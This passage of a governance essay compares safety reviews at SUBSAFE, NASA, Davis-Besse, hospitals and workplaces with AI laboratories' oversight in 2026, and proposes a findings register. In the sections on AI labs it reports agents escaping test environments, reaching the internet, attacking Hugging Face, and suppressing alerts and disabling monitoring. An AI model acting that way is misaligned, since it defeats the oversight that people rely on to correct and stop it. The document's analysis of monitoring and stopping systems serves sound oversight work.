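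SUBSAFE itself has needed reform. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme to see whether its discipline had lasted, and as a result the safety and quality office became an independent organisation the following year. Requiring evidence also does not prevent people from falsifying it. Between 1985 and 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel meant for submarines, and the Navy accepted the castings because the paperwork looked complete. Auditors need to repeat some measurements themselves, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

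No submarine has sunk while certified under SUBSAFE, although we cannot tell from that record alone how much the programme contributed. An AI laboratory could copy its structure by choosing two or three hazards, such as theft of model weights and agents escaping from a test, and refusing to proceed without evidence that someone else can check. The evidence would be weaker than the Navy's because a model, unlike a weld, may behave differently when it is being tested.

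### NASA after Challenger

After losing Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint and created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Despite this reporting line, the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, who depended on the programme and the space centres for much of their funding. Between 1993 and 2002, the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 to 17,500.

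In March 2000 an independent team that NASA had set up after a shuttle flight with wiring and engine faults warned the agency not to accept risks merely because earlier flights had succeeded. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, warned about budgets and ageing equipment. In 2001 NASA removed five of the panel's nine members. The agency said it wanted newer expertise, but some of the removed members thought it wanted less criticism. In April 2002 the departing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too small, though he did not expect the next flight to fail.

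NASA could launch the next shuttle without acting on the panel's warnings, and it treated a more specific finding in much the same way. The shuttle's requirements did not allow debris to strike it during launch, but insulating foam had been coming off the fuel tank since the first flight. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked the tank's engineers to find the cause but did not make the answer a condition for flying again, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's next mission.

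On that mission, in January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them because they did not believe foam could threaten the shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have proved it. It found that practices from the time of Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about deviations from expected performance.

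The board cited SUBSAFE as a model and recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, with the sole power to grant waivers. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them on the record, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely, though that does not prove his decision was right. The process was a clear improvement on 2003 because a named person accepted the risk and gave reasons, but NASA's safety chief could still only advise.

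### Davis-Besse

A reviewer with the power to stop work may still not use it. At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, water containing boric acid leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. Staff saw acid deposits on the lid from 1996 onwards and never removed them completely. In 1999 rust-coloured particles began to clog the radiation monitors' filters, and staff replaced them far more often than usual. A photograph from April 2000 shows rust-red deposits running down from openings around the lid. In 1990 engineers had proposed larger openings for inspection and cleaning, but managers repeatedly postponed the work.

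Each sign had an acceptable explanation, and someone treated it as a maintenance problem. The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer, so its inspectors had little reason to connect the signs.

In August 2001, after inspectors had found dangerous cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check their lids by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had acted largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, a criticism the NRC's chairman rejected.

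In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's coolant. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading accounts of its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The inspection found the cavity before the lining burst, so the NRC's insistence on an earlier date had some value. But managers at Davis-Besse and NASA treated missing evidence as a reason to continue, while under SUBSAFE it is a reason to keep the ship in port. That difference probably matters more than the number of reviews, because people who want to continue can nearly always find some uncertainty in a warning.

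### Who can stop an AI laboratory

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the development or release plans that depend on it may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's policy, they have to approve the report themselves only if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that the company's models add relatively little risk because other companies' models pose risks anyway.

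Requiring wider consent in that case is sensible, since a company can always point to a less careful competitor. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. One of the two people who approve the report may therefore also decide whether the argument plays a major role, and therefore whether anyone else gets a vote. Anthropic could give that judgement to the trust. The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

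Outside review of a Risk Report does not have to finish before the decision. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the review completed before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. Until it does, a serious criticism could arrive after the model is in use.

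Anthropic's employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it substantiates, and tell the board each quarter about all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. However, the policy sets no deadline for the correction and does not suspend the work in question in the meantime.

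Anthropic has also introduced a short pause that does not depend on a finding. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait gives staff a chance to find problems before the model speeds up their work. It does not extend automatically if they find one, so someone would still have to act on the finding.

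OpenAI divides a model's life into research, employee use and customer release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release.

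Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, notes that OpenAI made binding safety commitments to California when it restructured in 2025, including a committee to review each model. The committee can halt a release even if the company's framework would allow it. But the power to halt releases would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were still in testing.

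OpenAI has since built controls for that stage. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and tests, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely serious breach, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. As in SUBSAFE, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity needs.

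OpenAI's Control Room system carries out the stop. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model needs Control Room's authorization before it produces an answer. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a job halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The monitoring model can order the stop without human approval. If Control Room fails, it blocks frontier research models until it is working again, and OpenAI planned to extend this to its other research.

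This design is much better than one in which work continues whenever the safety system breaks down. Its weak point is detection, because a fast stop is useless if the monitor never raises the alarm. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company with this design therefore also needs people who look for problems its monitors missed.

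### What stopped work in 2026

AI companies and their testers stopped work several times in the second half of 2026:

| When | What stopped or waited | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular | Models had acted outside the limits of the tests |
| Summer | Anthropic's outside cyber tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Three incidents the company disclosed in July |
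| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models, until 1 October | A model in training had got round its restrictions and reached the internet |
| September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
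| November | Training of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | The company's decision to raise its own standards |

None of the accounts of these stops credits a scheduled review. In the first four cases, a model did something it should not have done and people reacted. The list is biased, however, because a scheduled review that quietly corrected a fault would not have made the news.

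The British tests show how much can happen before anyone reacts. They started on 25 July, and staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another laboratory's. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on the conditions for stopping a test, but this review would have been more useful before the tests began.

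Both companies restarted work in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by September, but some high-risk training environments remained on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI kept many jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. Tying each restart to a specific repair is sounder than setting a date, because the pressure to resume grows every day and the date may arrive before the repair is finished.

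OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned comes closest to an internal judgement stopping a release. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Because OpenAI gave up a planned release, the decision is good evidence that a safety finding can still prevail there. But the announcement came about a week after the company had paused training and a day before technology executives met President Trump, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release without those events.

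Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She added that there is no settled science for developing these systems safely and that all the companies are improvising. If she is right, a laboratory cannot rely on a pass mark alone, and somebody needs the authority to refuse approval when the evidence is merely poor.

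Outside pressure also grew over the summer, when more than 1,100 employees of four leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which prompted the letter and would have given the companies reason to pause even without it.

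Anthropic's delay in November is the only one in the table for which the company cites neither an incident nor a fault in a finished model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic did not meet the new standard at the time. So an assessment against a standard apparently did stop the work.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. It also notes that the company had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. The filing makes the delay more believable because, as the post accepts, a false statement there carries legal risk. But it does not show whether the new standard was demanding. Auditors inside the company could settle that if they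 saw the standard before the work started and confirmed that Anthropic had met it before training resumed.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents were escaping from the test environment. If that is true, the case resembles Davis-Besse, where evidence existed for years before anyone treated it as a reason to stop.

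The complaint says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone should not be held against OpenAI, because a company that looked less carefully would have fewer incidents to report. What OpenAI did after each incident, and how soon, matters more.

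OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, citing its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also says it will keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims.

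Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts very many violations. An order would give someone outside the company real power over its testing. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. By then, the models involved will be obsolete. Amodei's proposed legislation would act sooner because, according to Mathur, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

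### A register of findings

Most findings will never reach a court or a regulator, so a laboratory needs its own means of making sure that someone acts on them. A findings register lists every problem that an audit, a test, an incident or an employee has brought to light. For each one it names a person who must correct it, sets a deadline, and states what will happen if the deadline passes. The premise register described earlier records what would prove the strategy wrong. The findings register records what has already gone wrong. These entries come from an imaginary laboratory:

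| Finding | Owner | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Proof of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reached the internet through a misconfigured server | Head of research systems | 3 days, with agent training paused meanwhile | Training stays paused | People who did not make the repair try the same route and 20 variants, and all fail |
| Night alerts go to one person, who may be asleep | Head of operations | 14 days | Agents do not run at night | Staff stop an agent within 15 minutes in two unannounced night drills |
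| Former contractors can still log in to a system that stores model weights | Head of security | 2 days | All contractors lose access | An auditor tries 50 old accounts chosen at random |
| The tests in a risk report used an earlier version of the model | Head of testing | Before release | No release | Someone outside the testing team repeats the main tests on the final version |

The fourth column makes the register enforceable. NASA's request to explain the foam loss had an owner and a deadline, but no work stopped when the deadline moved. In this register, work stops unless somebody makes a decision, so a busy or reluctant manager cannot keep it going by doing nothing.

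Owners will sometimes need more time for good reasons. The laboratory could let the safety officer grant one extension, with a written reason and a temporary safeguard, and send any further request to a board committee. The manager whose project the stop would hurt should have no say in either decision. A finding about that manager's own decision should bypass them from the start, and the most serious findings should reach the committee on the day someone records them. Auditors should be able to read the register and add entries, or the company could leave out their most awkward findings.

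The safest rule is to close a finding only after the test that revealed the defect has been repeated and someone other than the owner has judged the result. A promise, a budget or a plan is not enough. The laboratory should keep the evidence and recheck a random sample of closed findings six months later, since repairs may not last. It should treat a lowered severity rating with the same suspicion as a closure, because a manager who cannot fix a serious problem in time may downgrade it instead.

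If every finding could stop work, people would become reluctant to record any. The laboratory should therefore reserve automatic stops for a short list of hazards, as SUBSAFE does, and give other findings ordinary deadlines. Staff will argue about what belongs on the list, but they can do so before a release depends on the outcome.

### Forty findings raised, thirty closed

Suppose a laboratory records 40 findings a year and closes 30. Its managers can truthfully tell the board that they close three findings for every four they record, even though the backlog grows by ten a year. The board also cannot tell from the number of open findings which ones are waiting.

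Suppose 40 findings are recorded each year and staff close 30 a year. If they always close the oldest first, after *T* years they have closed everything recorded in the first 3*T*/4 years, so the oldest open finding is *T*/4 years old. If ten of each year's findings are difficult or expensive, and staff close the 30 easy ones promptly and leave the others, the oldest open finding is *T* years old.

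| Years since the register began | Open findings | Age of the oldest if staff close the oldest first | Age of the oldest if staff close only the easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 2 | 20 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 4 | 40 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 8 | 80 | 2 years | 8 years |

Suppose two laboratories have each closed 120 findings after four years and still have 40 open. The first is short of staff, so it is slow to address every problem. The second is avoiding its hardest problems, some of which have been open since the register began. A board that sees only totals cannot tell the two laboratories apart, so it should ask for the age of the oldest serious finding, the number of extensions and the reason for each.

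If the laboratory starts closing 40 findings a year, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink. To clear the 40 old findings within two years while new ones keep arriving at the same rate, it has to close 60 a year, twice as many as before. The board may have to move people from other projects or slow the work that produces the findings.

Managers can also make the backlog shrink by recording fewer findings. A fall from 40 findings a year to 20 may mean the laboratory has become safer, or that its auditors have less access and its employees have stopped reporting problems. Large totals are also hard to interpret. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is probably a lot of useful work, but a director would also need to know how many issues remain open, how serious they are and how long the oldest has gone unfixed.

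## Testing whether the reviews prevent decay

A laboratory that closes all its review findings on time still doesn't know whether the reviews make a disaster less likely. To find out, researchers have to compare the amount of harm in organisations that had a review with the amount in similar ones that did not. They have mostly managed this where harm is common, such as in factories and hospitals.

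### Random inspections in California

Workplace inspections are hard to study because inspectors often come after an accident or a complaint. The workplaces they visit are therefore unusually dangerous, and injuries tend to fall after a very bad year whether or not anyone inspects. But between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator also chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not inspected.

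After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury claims cost 26% less. Levine (2012) told a congressional hearing that the decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs or closed firms, but their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, the reported injury rate at very large factories more than doubled after the regulator fined a few of them for poor records. An AI laboratory that judged its audits by the number of incidents staff report could be misled in the same way.

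Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The Department of Labor's summary rates the evidence only as moderate, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the random draw and had to construct the comparison group by matching. The department's rating seems fairer, but injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, so at least part of the effect is probably real. Several older studies found no effect, but none of them had random selection.

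These inspectors were looking for known hazards, had written rules to apply, and could issue fines. The result is good evidence for compliance audits with penalties, but much weaker evidence about whether a substantive audit would find a false premise in a safety strategy.

### What happens when hospital inspectors leave

Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months. In a 2017 study of elderly and disabled patients at 1,984 hospitals, Michael Barnett and colleagues at Harvard compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. About 7.03% of those admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22).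 At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the effect disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Infections and most other safety measures that inspectors check did not change, so the researchers suspect that doctors and nurses simply concentrated harder while someone was watching.

If the benefit lasts one week in a two-year cycle, it averages about one death avoided per 87,000 admissions. The study could not detect a constant benefit, such as good habits a hospital keeps up because inspectors might come any day. Still, it suggests that ordinary care falls slightly short of what the same staff can do, and that a visit every two years doesn't fix this.

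Other evidence from hospitals is thin, despite the popularity of accreditation. Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016) found two controlled studies for *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, their review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. In South Africa, hospitals in an accreditation programme raised their compliance with its standards from 48% to 78% in two years, while the comparison hospitals stayed at 43%. But eight indicators of the quality of care improved by a median of only 2.4%. In England, infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA were already falling when an inspection programme began, and the programme did not speed up the fall. The reviewers rated the certainty of both results as very low.

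A later and much larger experiment in Kenya covered all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022), in *Randomized Regulation*, divided the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get regular government inspections. Inspectors could recommend closing a facility or give it a deadline to improve. Some months after the inspections ended, the research team checked the facilities itself, and those in the inspected markets scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on patient safety. Facilities had also spent more on improvements than the rules required. The researchers had no usable data on deaths or infections, so they had to assume that a better score means safer patients. Their working paper had not been peer-reviewed.

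In some of the Kenyan markets, facilities also had to display a grade from A to D. The grades had no detectable effect beyond that of the inspections.

Unlike the Cochrane review, weaker studies of accreditation mostly favor it. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counts 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that did not. But well-run hospitals may find it easier to comply, and a before-and-after study can attribute to accreditation an improvement that would have happened anyway. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, which has this limitation, reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used comparison hospitals and found no significant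 benefit, and possibly more deaths.

### Peer review of nuclear plants and airlines

Disasters are too rare to count in the same way. If an organisation has gone *n* years without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten years without an accident are therefore compatible with a rate of one every three or four years.

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the other companies' chief executives see them, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this can work, using the example of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania,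 where operators had been sleeping on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987. Early the next year the institute sent the owner's board a scathing judgement of the company's management, and its two top executives soon left. However, the institute had already criticised the plant for years with little result.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules, companies trained operators on better simulators, and some of the worst plants closed. Owners also had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Because every company joined the institute, there is no comparison group. The institute visited each plant about every two years, so its teams must have been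 to Davis-Besse more than once while acid was corroding the reactor's lid.

Airlines offer a comparison between audited and unaudited organizations. The International Air Transport Association has run a safety audit since 2003, which its members must pass about every two years, and it regularly reports that airlines on its audit register have fewer accidents per flight than others. The audit may not explain all of that difference, because an airline has to be fairly safe to get on the register, and those that pass also tend to have newer aircraft and to come from countries with stricter regulators.

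Levine explains a similar problem in an American scheme for employers with good safety records. Suppose 100 firms adopt the scheme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Injuries will still fall at some firms by chance, and only those firms can join. The members will therefore show a decline in injuries since they adopted the methods. To test airline audits fairly, researchers would have to follow every airline that applied, including those that failed.

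### Twenty-one submarines

The US Navy's record under SUBSAFE looks far better. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) lists 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and one since the programme began. The earlier accidents killed 454 people, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

From the first of these losses to the sinking of Thresher is 48 years, or one loss every three years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines between June 1963 and November 2026. If losses happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of one or none when 21 are expected is

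e⁻²¹ × (1 + 21) ≈ 0.000000017,

or about one in 60 million. Luck is not a serious explanation, so something made American submarines much safer. It is much harder to tell whether SUBSAFE did, let alone its audits.

Most of the earlier losses had causes that SUBSAFE does not address. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, describes what happened to each vessel. Of the 16, seven sank after a collision or ramming, one ran aground and one had a battery explosion. Two disappeared for unknown reasons. Only five sank because of flooding or a failure of the hull, the accidents SUBSAFE exists to prevent. The early period also includes two world wars and primitive submarines, so the years after 1945 make a fairer baseline. The result depends heavily on these choices:

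| Losses used as the baseline | Number | Expected since June 1963 | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, 1915–1963 | 16 | 21 | 1 in 60 million |
| All causes, from the end of the Second World War | 3 | 11 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Flooding or hull failure, 1915–1963 | 5 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| Flooding or hull failure, from the end of the Second World War | 1 | 3.6 | 1 in 8 |

The only loss in the last row is Thresher. Because that accident led to SUBSAFE, any baseline that ends in April 1963 always ends with a loss, which makes the earlier rate look higher than it was. Without Thresher, the postwar period has no flooding losses to compare with.

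A shrinking fleet explains little of the gap. The Navy had 119 submarines in 1963 (*U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1960-1969*), up from an average of about 70 from 1917 to 1923 (Naval Historical Center, *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels*). The fleet became much smaller only after the Cold War. Changes in technology explain more. Nuclear submarines spend little time on the surface, where ships used to run into them, and radar and sonar have improved.

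Foreign navies offer a rough comparison. Britain has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, 12 years before SUBSAFE began, although its fleet is smaller. Seven Soviet and Russian nuclear submarines have sunk, one of them scuttled. So modern submarines can still sink, and a navy can avoid losses without the American programme. Even if SUBSAFE explains the American record on flooding, that record can't show how much the audits contributed, because the programme introduced them together with new design requirements and controls on materials.

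The Naval Sea Systems Command's claim that the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine excludes Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board. A memorandum quoted in the Congressional Record (1999) shows that the Navy did not expect to certify Scorpion fully until 1974. When operations were urgent, the Navy sometimes postponed part of the safety work and let a submarine sail with a shallower depth limit. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. That may be right, but Cox notes that the official investigations never settled on a cause. Whatever the cause, the Navy was making exceptions to its new rules within five years of losing Thresher.

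### Power's criticism

A sceptic could explain many of these results by saying that audits mainly make people feel safe. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they check its system of controls, which in practice means its records, committees and signatures. Organisations learn to produce these. Some keep the paperwork separate from the real work, while in others staff start to do whatever is easiest to audit. When an audited organisation fails, people usually call for more audits, and few ask whether the earlier ones were useful.

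The South African hospitals fit this description well. Their compliance rose by 30 percentage points, but care barely improved. The Nimrod safety case and Gujarat's old pollution audit system also fit.

But Power's argument cannot explain why injuries fell in California, where the evidence came from insurance claims that the inspectors had no part in. It also does not easily explain why facilities in Kenya bought more equipment than they needed to pass, or why the reformed audits in Gujarat reduced pollution. In all three places, someone inspected the physical workplace or its emissions, an authority could impose penalties, and researchers measured the result separately. There are too few studies to show which of these conditions matters most. The evidence on deaths in American hospitals does not clearly support either side, because the benefit was real but had little to do with what the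 inspectors were checking.

Power's criticism is therefore strongest against audits of documents, and much of what an AI laboratory would give an auditor is documents. An audit that confirms the safety committee met every month could easily be an empty ritual, but one in which outsiders try to copy the model weights is much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

### Measuring decay before an accident

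In the mid-1980s, when the US Navy had not lost a submarine for more than 15 years, its reviews found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", according to Sullivan's summary. Staff were starting to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy's loss record would not have revealed this problem. The findings are some of the best evidence that a review can detect decay before it kills anyone.

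A laboratory can look for the same signs with a few regular measurements:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects that reviewers find | The share falls | Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones |
| Repeat findings | More of this year's findings also appeared in earlier audits | Auditors may give up reporting a problem that nobody fixes |
| Overdue actions | The oldest serious one keeps getting older | Managers may extend the deadlines |
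| Exceptions granted | Managers renew exceptions instead of letting them end | Staff may break the rule without asking for an exception |
| Rules loosened and tightened | Loosening dominates, especially before releases | Ten trivial tightenings can hide one serious loosening |
| Announced and unannounced checks | The gap between the results widens | Word of the unannounced check may get out |

Planted defects can be used to estimate how many real faults a review missed. Suppose an audit team hides 20 faults in a set of test reports, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 21 real faults. If they are as good at finding real faults as planted ones, they found 70% of both, so there were about 21/0.7, or 30, real faults, nine of which they missed. With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would leave between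 about 4 and 23 real faults undiscovered. Even so, the estimate is far more informative to the board than the number of faults found alone.

The measure in the last row of the table is probably the hardest to fake. If staff stop a misbehaving agent in 6 minutes during an announced drill but take 18 minutes in a surprise one, the difference shows how much the laboratory's performance depends on preparation. The hospital study measured a similar gap in patient deaths.

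Someone outside the company should classify the rule changes being counted, because the company will usually describe a loosening as a clarification. They should also note how much each change matters and how close in time it was to a release. A single exception to a rule may be harmless, like the first postponed safety item on a submarine, but a list of exceptions that grows every year suggests that either the rule or the company's discipline in following it has failed.

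A large laboratory could also test its audits directly, as California's regulator did by accident. It could audit a randomly chosen half of its research teams now and the rest six months later, then compare how often the two groups' agents exceeded their permissions in between. Automated monitors would have to count the incidents, because audited teams might report more of them and distort the result. To distinguish a 9% improvement from chance, the laboratory would need around 1,000 incidents in each half. With only 40 in each half, the audits would have to prevent about 40% of incidents for the laboratory to be reasonably sure they worked.

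### Scorecards of AI developers

Outsiders cannot make most of these measurements, so they grade what AI companies publish. The most prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts graded each company in six domains, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two domains most relevant to governance decay.

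| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

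The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Outside graders can therefore detect loosened rules, at least when the rules are public.

The overall grades are a poor measure of decay, however. Between the two editions, Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause, yet its grade stayed at C+. The panel criticised the change, but a grade that combines so many indicators can stay level while an important rule disappears. A company's grade could also fall without the company having changed anything, because the summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

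Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and a company that publishes little will score badly even if its private practice is good. Two of the indicators, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, reward cooperation and agreement more than safety. The evidence stops on 3 June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had just come top in risk assessment. One incident does not refute a grade, especially one as middling as a C+, but nobody has yet shown that companies with better grades have fewer accidents. That would be difficult to show with only nine companies, and the more open ones are likely to report more incidents.

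Other projects check particular promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used companies' disclosures to score 16 of them on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average company scored just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. A low score there could mean that a company has weak security or that it hasn't disclosed its measures, and keeping some security details private is sensible. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has monitored companies' policy pages for edits, including unannounced ones. This monitoring is similar to the count of loosened and tightened rules in the earlier table, but it cannot reveal exceptions that a company grants privately.

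Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, also graded 12 AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. SaferAI had earlier compared successive versions of Anthropic's policy and lowered the rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when version 2.0 came out, mainly because the new text was less specific. Comparing versions is more informative about decay than ranking companies, because the company and the criteria stay the same and only the text changes.

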